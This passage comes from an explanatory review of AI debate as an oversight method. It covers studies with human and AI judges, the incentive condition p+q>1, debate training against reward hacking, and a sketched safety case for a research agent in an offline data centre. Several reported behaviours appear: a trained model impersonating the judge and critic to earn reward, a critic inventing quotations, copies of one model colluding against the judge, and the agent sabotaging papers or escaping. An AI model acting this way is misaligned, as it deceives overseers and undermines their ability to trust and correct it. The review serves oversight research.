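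With better AI debaters, debate again made judges more accurate. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), models wrote up to 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive. Human judges were right 60% of the time on their own, 78% with a single adviser and 88% with a debate. AI judges were right 48%, 54% and 76% of the time. Again, the debaters had read a story that the judge had not, and they could show certified quotations from it. Khan and colleagues warn that without certification, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a version of the story in which that answer was right.

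Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, then tested debate on nine sets of questions, with AI models as both debaters and judges. When only the debaters had the source article, judges did better with debate than alone, but not as well as judges who had read the article. On the other questions, which included mathematics, logic and general science, debate gave a weaker judge a small advantage or none. Debate beat consultancy on every set, but Kenton and colleagues thought consultancy was probably an easy baseline.

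These results make sense if debate helps mostly by showing the judge where the crux is. The judge needs little more than that when one sentence in a document decides the question. But if the judge already has all the facts and lacks the skill to reason from them, someone still has to do that reasoning after the debaters have found the crux. A debate about the unlearning report would involve both situations. Bob can show the judge a line in the logs about which textbooks the agent used, but I expect no such line to settle whether the test represents deployment.

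Researchers have found it hard to test a large gap in skill directly. *NYU Code Debates Update Postmortem* describes two small pilots in which five people who could not program judged what a piece of code would output. The researchers dropped the project because the models argued too poorly for wrong answers on easy questions and made too many mistakes on hard ones. They do not count this as evidence against debate, because an experiment on resisting deception requires models that can deceive competently.

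### Judges who already have an opinion

People have no prior beliefs about an obscure science fiction story, but a safety researcher will usually have an opinion about unlearning. Two later studies tested judges who had taken a position before they saw the debate.

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges rated factual claims as true or false, questioned either one copy of GPT-4o (consultancy) or two (debate), and then rated the claims again. The copies had access to relevant sources. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultations. Both groups of judges gained about seven points from debate, although for the sceptics its advantage over consultancy was small enough to be chance.

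The single adviser did the most damage when it argued for a false answer to judges who had started with the correct one. It persuaded about half of them to switch. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports a similar weakness in one-to-one conversations with AI, where true and false claims were equally persuasive to people who had little confidence in their initial answer. An opponent seems valuable partly because it protects judges who start out right.

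*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in all. The questions were about scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic airliners and mirror-image molecules. In the main debate experiment, 92 people each chose between two statements, read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain.

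People's changes of mind are more informative than the averages. Of the 54 people who began with the wrong answer, 19 switched to the right one, while only 4 of the 38 who began with the right answer abandoned it. In the consultancy experiment, 16 of the 39 who began with the wrong answer switched to the right one, and 18 of the 41 who began with the right answer abandoned it, so people changed their minds about equally often whether they began right or wrong. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

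Debate clearly moved people in the right direction, but it did not make them reliable. Someone choosing between the two options by coin toss would get at least 53 out of 92 right about 9% of the time. A developer could not base a release decision on such an unreliable judge. The participants were also laypeople reading short arguments about facts that anyone can look up, and Carro and colleagues wrote the statements without expert review. A safety researcher judging a research report would know more, but would face a harder question.

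AI judges did less well. Carro and colleagues used judges weaker than the debaters and first tested them without assigning them a belief. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, made no significant difference to that of two Gemini models, and seemed to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. When instructed to hold a false belief about the topic, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after.

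Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, which agrees with the earlier experiments. The AI judges probably knew many of the answers already. The instructed judges may also have struggled because they were told both to keep to their assigned view and to revise it if the debate gave good reasons. Rahman and colleagues had found the opposite for AI judges with assigned personas, which reached 78.5% accuracy, well above the human judges. So the evidence doesn't show that AI models are bad judges in general, but a developer who wants a model to judge thousands of debates should first test it on similar questions with known answers.

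### Who chooses what to argue about

Debate can be expected to find cruxes only so far as debaters gain by raising them. If Bob knows of a decisive flaw and can demonstrate it, he has good reason to raise it, but another point may be easier to win. The ten unlearning evaluations all assume that a model's outputs will reveal whatever knowledge it retains. Suppose one of them also contains a grading error. The judge can confirm the error in five minutes, while the shared assumption takes an hour to explain, so Bob may well choose the error. Alice can also steer the debate, by conceding small points quickly and contesting the one where her evidence looks best. A judge who assumes that the transcript covers everything in dispute will then spend their time on a real but minor fault.

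Debate does not guarantee that the decisive flaw will come up. Michael and colleagues reviewed the debates that ended in a wrong verdict and found that the honest debater had failed to use important evidence in 46% of them and had not responded to the other side in 21%. They reviewed only about 25 such debates, but the debaters were skilled people who had the entire story. Khan and colleagues found much the same with AI debaters, whose most common failure was a weak argument for the correct answer, usually because they chose quotations badly.

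Both groups expect stronger debaters to do better, which is plausible when a debater overlooks evidence it has. Greater skill may not help much with an obfuscated argument, where Bob can tell that something is wrong but can't locate the error. It won't help if Alice and Bob are copies of one model and share a blind spot. A developer could run several debates and collect the objections. If each Bob had an independent 60% chance of raising the flaw, four of them would all miss it less than 3% of the time, but copies of the same model are likely to miss the same things.

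A point that is decisive for the debaters may also be irrelevant to the judge. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) argued that to know which arguments are relevant, debaters need to understand the values of the person they are helping, and that people differ too much for one debater to serve them all. For example, Alice and Bob might spend the whole debate arguing about whether a week of unrestricted fine-tuning would restore the ability. If the developer has already decided never to allow such fine-tuning and is confident in its security, the answer would not change its decision. The developer might care far more about whether the unlearning damaged the model's ability to help with vaccine research, which neither debater had any reason to mention.

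### Letting the judge ask questions

An obvious remedy is to let the judge steer the debate. In the experiments by Michael and colleagues, judges reported a probability for each answer after every round, and the debaters could see these probabilities, so they knew which arguments had worked. Khan and colleagues tested the effect of judges' questions by comparing finished transcripts with debates in which the judge could intervene. Human judges were equally accurate either way, which surprised Khan and colleagues because questions let a judge direct the debate towards whatever they are most unsure about.

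One explanation is that a judge who has not seen the evidence does not know what to ask for. In the consultations Michael and colleagues studied, the judge failed to extract key evidence from a dishonest adviser in 52% of the cases that ended in a wrong verdict. Questions are therefore a poor substitute for an informed opponent. They could still help keep the debate relevant to the judge's decision. These experiments barely tested that, because every judge was looking for the answer that the question's author had marked as correct. A developer knows what it is deciding and why, but the debaters may not. The judge could state before the debate which findings would change the decision, and the debaters could then argue about those.

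That would also tell the debaters what the judge finds persuasive. Michael and colleagues suggest letting debaters gather information about the judge's situation before committing to an answer, but warn that a debater could use the exchange to talk the judge into a harmful framing of the question. This would be harder if the judge wrote down which findings would be decisive before either debater spoke, but the judge would then be making an uninformed guess about what matters.

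Cross-examination lets someone better informed ask the questions. Bob can ask a saved copy of Alice whether any of the ten evaluations would detect a model that withholds what it knows. If the copy says no, it exposes the shared assumption. If it falsely says yes, Bob has a specific claim to attack. This makes it harder for Alice to avoid a topic Bob has thought of, but it doesn't help with flaws he hasn't thought of. None of these judge studies included this kind of cross-examination, so they don't show how often it would reveal a crux that ordinary debate misses.

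If the questions don't produce a satisfactory answer, the judge can still leave the debate unresolved, and judges seem to have some sense of when to do so. When Khan and colleagues discarded human verdicts given with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and the judges were right on 94% of them. At the same threshold, Carro and colleagues found 74% accuracy. Confidence was a much better guide when the judge could check quotations from a story than when the judge had to weigh competing claims about the world. Disputes over what an alignment experiment means look more like the second case.

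## Using debate to make false claims costly

A judge who is too unreliable to decide whether to release a model may still be good enough to train a debater, because training uses thousands of verdicts and shifts the model's behaviour towards whatever wins more often. On this view, debate can work even if the judge misses many lies, as long as lying wins less often than honesty.

### The 2018 conjecture

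Irving and colleagues conjectured that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but left experiments to test this. The conjecture could hold for arithmetic but not for forecasts, or for one judge but not another. It is plausible because a liar has to keep a whole story consistent, while the opponent needs only one flaw in it. But the opponent has to find that flaw and then get the judge to see it. Obfuscated arguments keep the opponent from finding the flaw, and pointing it out doesn't help if the judge cannot follow the explanation.

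Even if the conjecture is true, training has to reach the honest equilibrium and stay there. Irving and colleagues explain that it might not stay, because once both debaters are honest, neither gets any practice at countering lies. They may forget how, and then a debater that happens to lie would win.

### When honesty pays better

Suppose Alice knows whether the unlearning method worked and can report either result. She gets +1 if the judge sides with her and −1 if not. Let *p* be the chance that Bob exposes a false claim, and *q* the chance that the judge upholds a true one. Her average rewards are:

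- for a true claim, *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1
- for a false claim, (1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p*

Honesty pays better exactly when 2*q* − 1 is greater than 1 − 2*p*, which simplifies to *p* + *q* > 1.

If Bob exposes only 30% of false claims but the judge upholds 90% of true ones, the two rates sum to 1.2. The average reward is 0.4 for a lie and 0.8 for a true claim, so training favours honesty even though most lies win their debates. Now suppose Bob still exposes 30% of false claims, but his objections sway the judge so easily that the judge upholds only 60% of true ones. The sum falls to 0.9. The average reward is still 0.4 for a lie but only 0.2 for a true claim, so training favours lying.

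A heavier penalty for losing does not fix this. If a win earns *W* and a loss subtracts *L*, the advantage of honesty is (*W* + *L*)(*p* + *q* − 1), which changes sign at *p* + *q* = 1 whatever *W* and *L* are. The judge cannot tell a lie that Bob caught from a truth that it wrongly rejected, so the heavier penalty falls on both. It can also make silence the best policy. For example, if *q* is 0.8, *W* is 1 and *L* is 5, a true claim loses 0.2 on average.

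Obfuscated arguments are as much of a problem here as for the theorems. If true and false arguments of some kind look alike to the judge even after Bob has spoken, the judge upholds both at the same rate. Then *q* = 1 − *p*, so *p* + *q* is exactly 1, whatever that rate is. If the judge rejects every long argument, for example, *p* is 1 and *q* is 0, and Alice has no reason to prefer the truth.

The same condition appears in the theory of reinforcement learning, the kind of training that raises the probability of whatever earned more reward. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, studied training with a checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones. They measured its quality by *J*, the rate at which it accepts right answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. In the notation above, *J* is *q* − (1 − *p*), or *p* + *q* − 1. In their simplest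 model, the share *b* of wrong answers changes at the rate

−η · *J* · *b*²(1 − *b*)² / σ

where η is the speed of learning and σ is the spread of the rewards. When *J* is positive, wrong answers die out, and errors by the checker only slow this down. When *J* is negative, wrong answers take over. Rad and colleagues saw the same switch when they trained a small model to write Python programs and corrupted its rewards at random.

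This result makes the incentive view more plausible, because it implies that even a very unreliable judge could train a model well. In debate, however, Alice and Bob both keep learning, which changes *p* and *q*. The formula therefore gives the direction of training only at one moment, and *p* + *q* can start at 1.3 and later fall below 1.

### Averages that hide a bad class of claims

Different kinds of claims also have different values of *p* and *q*. The table below illustrates this with invented figures for a research agent. Nine in ten of its claims are assumed to be routine, such as how many test questions it used, and the rest are about whether a result from a small model carries over to a large one.

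| Claims | *p* | *q* | *p* + *q* | Reward for truth | Reward for falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine (90%) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.80 | 0.80 | −0.80 |
| Carrying over to large models (10%) | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| All claims | 0.84 | 0.87 | 1.71 | 0.74 | −0.68 |

A model that can tell the two kinds of claim apart will learn to report routine facts accurately and to overstate how far they generalise, so a developer who looked only at the bottom row would overestimate how strongly training favours honesty. Claims about generalisation matter more for a safety assessment, and they are also the claims for which developers are least able to measure *p* and *q*. The habit of honesty might carry over to them from the routine claims, but the rewards on them would favour overstatement.

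*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports controlled experiments with checkers that make systematic errors, always misjudging answers with a certain property. Depending on the property, training slowed, stalled or collapsed. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this literature, concludes that the damage depends less on how often a checker is wrong than on whether the model can find the error and reproduce it. The review calls the evidence strong in a narrow set of settings and thin elsewhere.

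Models do not always exploit such errors. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models on 250 short Python exercises, rewarding some runs using the usual three or so tests per exercise and others using about a hundred stricter ones. The weak tests accepted the same wrong programs every time, mostly on exercises Zhang had flagged in advance. An audit of the main model's programs confirmed real bugs in about 48% of those that passed the weak tests but failed the strict ones. Yet on new exercises, the models trained with the weak tests ended only 0.2 percentage points behind the others, and wrongly rewarded programs did not become more common during training.

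The models made the same mistakes before training, which suggests that training didn't teach them to look for flaws in the tests. They had at most 1.5 billion parameters and were trained for 400 steps against fixed tests. A capable model that writes prose for a judge has many more ways to earn undeserved reward.

### Training models on debate

Researchers have trained debaters only on questions with known answers. They mostly keep the answers out of the reward and use them afterwards to see whether the model has become more accurate or just better at persuading the judge. Nobody has yet published a comparable result on fuzzy tasks.

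The first success came from Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to debate copies of itself about short stories. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, could see the stories only through quotations. Training the debaters on the judge's confidence raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Training a model to persuade the judge with no opponent produced no such improvement, so the opponent seemed to make persuasive skill more helpful to the judge. But Arnesen and colleagues assigned each debater a side, so no debater could respond to the rewards by giving up a false answer, and the experiment could not measure whether the debaters became more honest.

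Later experiments let the first debater choose its own answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) measured the labels that training would use, without doing any training. A stronger model answered programming problems or visual logic puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. This was compared with a judge that saw only the first model's defense of its own answer.

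The critic helped in three of the five model pairs tested. In those three, the judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, and it rejected about as many right answers as before. So *p* rose and *q* stayed about the same, which widens the gap between the rewards for truth and falsehood by 0.15 to 0.20. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added no measurable benefit.

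In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge largely stopped checking answers for itself. Without a critic, one of these judges worked through the problem in 67–82% of its correct verdicts. With a critic, it did so in only 16–31%, and mostly summarised what each side had said instead. Adding a critic does not by itself raise *p*. Elasky and colleagues recommend that developers test whether the critic beats the judge on the kind of task they care about before using debate to assign rewards, but they caution that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

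### The largest training experiment

In August 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind published the strongest evidence so far that debate changes what a model learns. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied reward hacking, which is what happens when a model learns to earn reward by exploiting errors in how the judge scores it. (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the rewards.) They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on hard competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a judge that did not learn. They compared three kinds of training:

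- In the baseline, Alice wrote a solution and the judge decided whether her final answer was correct.
- In debate, Bob criticised the solution before the judge decided. One model played both roles, and Bob received whatever share of the judge's eight votes Alice did not.
- In the third kind, an automatic checker compared Alice's answer with the known one, which gave an approximate upper limit on what training could achieve.

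Peak accuracy on held-out problems was 72.6% for the baseline, 74.7% for debate and 77.3% for the automatic checker, which served as the upper limit. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the checker.

The two-point gain is small and matters less than what happened after accuracy peaked. In the baseline, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. Before a third of training was over, about 90% of her solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or Bob, and the judge's reasoning later shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With debate, Alice did not develop these habits, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak. A plateau is much safer than a peak followed by a fall, because a developer working on fuzzy tasks would not know when accuracy had peaked and so could not stop training there.

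It is unclear how much of this is due to debate. To keep two-player training stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter of the baseline's, and only half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems. Slower training could have delayed reward hacking even without Bob. A second experiment is less open to this objection because it also compared two forms of debate with each other. The researchers weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. Debate again beat the baseline, and letting Alice reply to Bob raised accuracy further, almost to the level debate had reached with the normal judge.

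In the closest thing to a direct test of lying, Kenton and colleagues told Alice to give wrong answers. She did at first, but during training she began to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, reaching about the same peak accuracy as a model that had never received it. The incentive condition predicts this when the sum is above 1. But the baseline also learned to ignore the instruction, so an opponent was not necessary. An instruction in a prompt is also much easier to train away than a goal the model has acquired for itself.

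The researchers also saw no sign that either debater forgot skills it had learned earlier in training, which Irving and colleagues had worried about. When the researchers matched each Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob, win rates settled after about 40% of training.

### What happened to the critic

In early runs without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge mistook length for substance. In the incentive condition, a Bob who always wins has a *p* of 1 and leaves Alice with a *q* of 0. The sum is exactly 1, so Alice gains nothing extra by being truthful. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that her accuracy collapsed in these runs in their blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which has the same title as the paper.

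Limiting each critique to between 50 and 150 words fixed this, but left Bob little room to explain a subtle error. By the end of training he still rarely conceded, even when his prompt told him to act as an honest broker and confirm correct solutions, because his reward favoured attacking everything. Against the weakened judge, he routinely invented quotations from Alice's solution. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models, debaters will hack the judge by default unless developers restrict them.

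Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept a dishonest Bob. After training, the developer keeps only Alice's first answer, so only that answer needs to be right. They compare Bob to a defence attorney who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty. The incentive condition partly supports them, since Bob can lie often without harm if his lies work better against false claims than against true ones. Kenton and colleagues discuss a concurrent experiment on easier mathematics problems in which this may have happened. The critic learned to win with spurious objections, but the other debater's accuracy still rose.

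However, the incentive to be honest then applies to only one of the two roles, and the same model learned both. A developer who trains a research agent this way rewards it for accurate reports as Alice and for invented objections as Bob. Kenton and colleagues did not test whether either habit carries over to other work, and they leave the effect of debate on deception to future research. A developer could train Bob as a separate model, but this would double the memory needed.

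It is also unclear whether Bob has to learn at all. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that works on debate, imitated training by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem and up to 50 critiques of each solution, then selecting those that did best with a weaker judge. The 28 problems came from programming, formal proof and visual puzzles. On the programming problems, choosing the solutions that most impressed the judge lowered accuracy, and adding a critic reversed this. Choosing the most effective critiques instead of typical ones made no measurable difference. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, however, a critic that did not learn was no better than no critic.

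The two results may be compatible. Choosing the best of a few samples puts far less optimization pressure on the first debater than a long training run does, and Arcadia Alignment suggests that a better critic may matter only once the first debater has learned to beat the fixed one. If so, a developer could begin with a fixed critic to save compute, but would have to notice when it stopped working.

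### Honest mistakes and misleading truths

The judge sees only an agent's statements, not its beliefs, so debate punishes honest mistakes and lies alike, in proportion to how easily Bob can expose them. This is useful when the agent could have caught the mistake. A research agent that keeps losing because of careless grading, for example, has a reason to check its grading. But an agent that could not have known better learns nothing from losing. An agent also wins if it states something it believes is false but that happens to be true.

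A reward for winning also encourages overconfidence. Suppose that *p* is 0.7 and *q* is 0.8, and that Alice thinks it equally likely that the unlearning method worked or failed. If she claims that it worked, she earns 0.6 when she is right and loses 0.4 when she is wrong, for an average of 0.1. If admitting that she doesn't know earns zero, training pushes her to present a guess as a finding. Developers could instead have Alice state a probability and reward her for accuracy, but then somebody has to find out whether the method worked, which is the original difficulty on fuzzy tasks.

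True but misleading claims are even harder to discourage. Alice can say that every attempt to restore the ability by further training failed, and leave out that all the attempts used general textbooks. Her statement is true, so a judge who rules only on truth should uphold it, and Alice wins more reliably as the judge gets better. The judge could instead penalise misleading omissions, but deciding which omissions matter is again a fuzzy judgement.

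The training experiments provide little evidence about this. In the Google DeepMind study, the judge ruled only on Alice's final answer, so a correct answer with a faulty derivation earned full reward. That does little harm in competition mathematics, where only the answer matters. But other researchers will rely on the reasoning in an alignment report, including the parts that did not affect the verdict.

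### Collusion between copies

Alice and Bob are often copies of one model, so they might cooperate against the judge. Bob could attack minor points and leave Alice's false conclusion unchallenged. If he can expose 70% of false claims when he tries, but tries on only half of them, *p* falls from 0.7 to 0.35. With a *q* of 0.6, *p* + *q* drops from 1.3 to 0.95, and Alice starts to benefit from lying.

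The usual answer is that Bob gives up a win every time he holds back, so training should teach him not to. This works if Bob's only aim is to win and he at least sometimes tries the decisive attack. Brown-Cohen and Kenton concede that models which are already misaligned could easily collude. They reply that debate training should start earlier, while models are not yet misaligned enough to do so, and that each step of training then discourages any move towards cooperation.

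That reply is reasonable for a developer who uses debate from early in training. It is much weaker for one who introduces debate only at the end, to vet a report by a model whose alignment is in doubt. Even a developer who starts early needs evidence that the model was not already colluding when debate began. A record of lively debates cannot provide that evidence, since colluding debaters could argue vigorously over things that don't matter. Using a different model as Bob would make coordination harder, but if that model were weaker, it would also miss more false claims.

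### Persuasion that outgrows the judge

Arcadia Alignment worries that on questions that are hard to verify, models will become more compelling faster than more accurate. One result from the Google DeepMind study supports this. When the researchers trained a model on a fifth of the problems, its ability to convince the judge carried over to new problems better than its ability to solve them did. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge has the same weaknesses on every question, while each mathematics problem needs its own skills. A trick learned on a few debates may therefore work on many others, including research debates that nobody can check.

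Convincing the judge of the truth was also surprisingly hard to learn. In a separate test, Bob learned to label Alice's solutions correctly when the researchers rewarded him for doing so, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. The 2018 conjecture requires a model both to find the error in a lie and to explain it to a weaker judge, and a model can be good at finding the error long before it is good at explaining it.

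The main reply is that Bob improves along with Alice, so the judge has help against her as she gets stronger. Bob can use whatever she learns about building a convincing argument to take it apart. The experiment with the weakened judge supports this, since an extra round made up for much of the judge's weakness. But the judge's reliability still fell during training, at about the same rate as the normal judge's did in the shorter debate. Elasky and colleagues also cite work on four kinds of oversight game, in which debate held up best against a stronger opponent but the success rate fell in every game as the opponent's lead grew.

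A developer would want to know when *p* or *q* has fallen far enough to bring the sum below 1. With mathematics problems, it can find out immediately by checking the known answers. For research claims, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest keeping a more powerful model out of training and using its verdicts in place of known answers. This check would reveal tricks that fool only the weaker judge. It would miss any misconception that both models share, so a claim that exploits one would keep earning reward in training.

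## Using debate with continued training where single errors do little harm

A debate-trained agent will still make some false claims, even if its rewards favour honesty overall. A developer that wants to use it for research therefore has to show that false claims will be rare and that a few of them will do little harm. In 2025, Buhl and colleagues sketched such an argument in the form of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting. It is a sketch because many details are hypothetical and some of the evidence does not exist yet.

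The argument is that debate training limits how often the agent is wrong, further training during deployment keeps that rate from rising, and the developer chooses a setting where errors at that rate cannot add up to a disaster. This requires a limit on the error rate rather than a correct verdict on any particular question, and it also depends on whether errors occur one at a time or together.

### An agent in an offline data centre

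Buhl and colleagues imagine an AI company that uses two copies of one model for its own research. One copy, the agent, works inside a data centre with no outside connection. Every so often, the researchers send it a question, and it can use the computers there freely for a fixed time, such as 12 hours. It then sends back something like a research paper, on work that would take a person one or two weeks. The company resets the data centre before the next run. The unlearning report could be one of these papers.

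The other copy talks with the researchers to help them brainstorm, set priorities and design studies, but it cannot run code. Buhl and colleagues call it the oracle, which is different from the human oracle in the theorems. The company logs and monitors this copy's conversations to catch misuse, questions outside the agreed subjects and attempts at manipulation. Both copies handle only conceptual and empirical questions about AI research. The company excludes questions of value and keeps to subjects on which it expects human judges to have less systematic bias.

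Debate continues during deployment. The debaters argue over each of the oracle's answers and each of the agent's actions, for example whether an action is the right next step for the research question. A model that imitates human judges picks the winner. At regular intervals, the company retrains the system on its own recent outputs, with the same rewards as before. This continued training during deployment is called online training. The company checks the finished paper more strictly. It trains a version of the model as a checker, has it debate questions such as whether the paper contains untrue claims, and uses the paper only if it passes all *n* debates.

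The sketch covers the agent but not the oracle, which would need a separate argument about persuasion or blackmail of researchers, misleading advice, and people relying on it too much. The company would also have to show that the two copies cannot coordinate in secret. For the agent, Buhl and colleagues name three dangers: false research papers, malicious code in its outputs, and escape from the data centre. They develop the argument only for false papers.

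### What makes a setting low-stakes

The idea that some settings can tolerate errors comes from *Low-stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021), which calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the AI's decisions. They care only about the AI's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. If the AI starts to behave badly, retraining changes its behaviour before anything irreversible happens.

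A low-stakes setting removes a difficulty that affects most other safety arguments. A model that behaved well in training may behave badly on inputs unlike those it was trained on, or may have behaved well only because it detected that it was being trained. The developer doesn't have to foresee these failures if single errors do little harm, because the model can make some mistakes on the new inputs and adapt as it trains on them.

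Christiano also gives a formal definition, which uses four quantities:

- *T* is the number of decisions the AI makes.
- *U*ₜ(*y*) is the expected value of the outcome if the AI outputs *y* at step *t* and then acts as an aligned AI would at every later step.
- ρ is the largest possible difference between *U*ₜ(*y*) and *U*ₜ(*y*′) for any two outputs, and so the most that one decision can cost. It is unrelated to the ρ that measures stability.
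- *k* is the latency, the number of steps before the developer can train on a decision and use the retrained model.

The goal is a total outcome within O(ρ*k*√*T*) of what an aligned AI would have achieved, where O(…) means "at most some constant times". The shortfall is called regret, and it can be bounded by looking at single decisions. If we start from a history in which every decision is the aligned one and replace these with the AI's real decisions one at a time, we end with the history that actually happened. Each replacement lowers the total outcome by *U*ₜ(*y*\*ₜ) − *U*ₜ(*y*ₜ), where *y*\*ₜ is the aligned output and *y*ₜ the real one. The regret is the sum of these losses, so a training method that keeps the sum small also keeps the total harm small.

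If ρ is 1, *k* is 10 and the constant is 1, the regret over 10,000 decisions is at most 1,000, or 0.1 per decision. Over a million decisions it is at most 10,000, or 0.01 per decision. The AI's average performance therefore gets closer to that of an aligned AI as it makes more decisions.

Mathematicians have proved the √*T* bound for the standard training method only when the loss is convex, which roughly means that every downhill path leads to the lowest point. Neural networks have no such guarantee. Christiano expects them to behave similarly anyway, because a failure to find the best model would hurt aligned and unaligned models alike, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training could find. He presents this as a heuristic argument and says experiments could change his mind.

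The bound also assumes a perfect objective, meaning that the rewards match *U*ₜ exactly. Debate cannot provide that. If the agent is still wrong in a fraction ε′ of cases once training has reached equilibrium, and each error can cost up to ρ, then *T* decisions can cost a further ρε′*T*. Buhl and colleagues accordingly suggest a bound of O(ρ*k*√*T* + ρε′*T*). With an ε′ of 1% and the other figures unchanged, the two terms compare as follows:

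| Decisions (*T*) | Regret from slow adaptation (ρ*k*√*T*) | Regret from errors that debate misses (ρε′*T*) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |

Beyond a million decisions, most of the possible harm comes from errors that debate fails to penalise, and more training on the same rewards does not remove them. The total harm from all these errors must therefore be tolerable, not just the harm from a few. Christiano warned that a world of low-stakes decisions could still be dangerous, because things might deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces each of which humans cannot understand".

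Another difficulty is that nobody can calculate *U*ₜ when the decision is made. As Christiano notes, the best decision may depend on facts that nobody learns until years later, so the realistic aim is to do as well as an aligned AI in expectation. Research decisions often depend on such facts. For example, if the unlearning report is wrong, the company may find out only when somebody restores the ability.

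### The four claims a developer must defend

The sketch has four main claims. In the table, ε is the highest error rate the developer will accept during deployment, and it is somewhat larger than ε′.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium of the game. | A proof that suitable debaters exist with realistic computing power, scores that have stopped rising, and exploration guarantees |
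| At equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a fraction ε′ of cases. | A proof that debate gives nearly the same answers as an exhaustive evaluation, and trial debates that measure the judges' errors |
| During deployment, the error rate stays below ε. | Evidence that the company retrains often enough and updates every copy |
| At an error rate of ε, the agent cannot cause an unacceptable outcome. | An analysis of how many bad actions sabotage takes, and a calculation of how likely that many are |

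There is little evidence about whether training would reach the right equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues point out that equilibria can be computed quickly in games where one player moves first and every option fits in a table, but debate is not such a game. Training may also be slow because intuitive knowledge is hard to put into explicit steps. Nobody yet knows how to get an exploration guarantee, which would be evidence that the model is not missing out on high reward from strategies it hasn't tried. Buhl and colleagues consider a model's avoidance of such strategies the main way that training could settle on the wrong equilibrium, but they call this "mostly a hunch" and leave the space for evidence blank.

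Nobody can compare the agent's answers with the truth, so the claim about correctness needs an indirect argument. Buhl and colleagues compare the answers with those of a full evaluation, in which a judge decides every branch of the argument. Debate is a shortcut for this evaluation. The developer has to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as the full evaluation, and that the full evaluation is usually right. A proof could establish the first, but the second depends on how often the judges make mistakes. The developer can measure their error rate on mathematics problems, but it may not be the same on research questions, and it is unclear how low it would have to be. The model that imitates the judges must also be accurate, and it might deliberately misreport what a person would decide, perhaps in collusion with the debaters. Buhl and colleagues hope to rule this out by testing whether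 the model is capable of such a scheme.

They had prover-estimator debate in mind for the proof, but it was still unpublished. In August 2026, the version of the sketch that UK AISI (the UK AI Security Institute) had posted on a forum still described the protocol as "forthcoming", although Brown-Cohen and colleagues had by then published and corrected it. Under their theorem, a low ε′ can require much more work from Bob. The theorem allows a share of wrong answers up to five times its error level, so up to a quarter could be wrong at the level of 0.05 used earlier to illustrate Bob's workload. An ε′ of 1% requires a level of 0.002, which makes the upper bound on Bob's work 625 times as large as at 0.05.

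The argument for online training and the offline data centre works with any source of reward that has a known error rate, including a lone judge. When a commenter asked why a developer with good judges would need anything more complicated, one of the sketch's authors answered that debaters find flaws the judge would miss and leave the judge only one subclaim to settle. So debate's contribution to this safety case, if it works, is a lower ε′.

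### Independent and shared errors

An error rate by itself does not say how likely sabotage is. Suppose that the agent takes 200 actions in a run, that 1% of its actions are bad, and that sabotaging a paper takes at least 10 bad actions. (Buhl and colleagues call this last number *Z* and give no figure for it.) To be cautious, they also treat every error as if it did the most harm it could. A run then contains two bad actions on average. If each action goes wrong independently of the others, the chance of 10 or more is

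Σ C(200, *j*) · 0.01ʲ · 0.99²⁰⁰⁻ʲ, summed from *j* = 10 to 200,

where C(200, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* actions out of 200. This comes to about 4 in 100,000.

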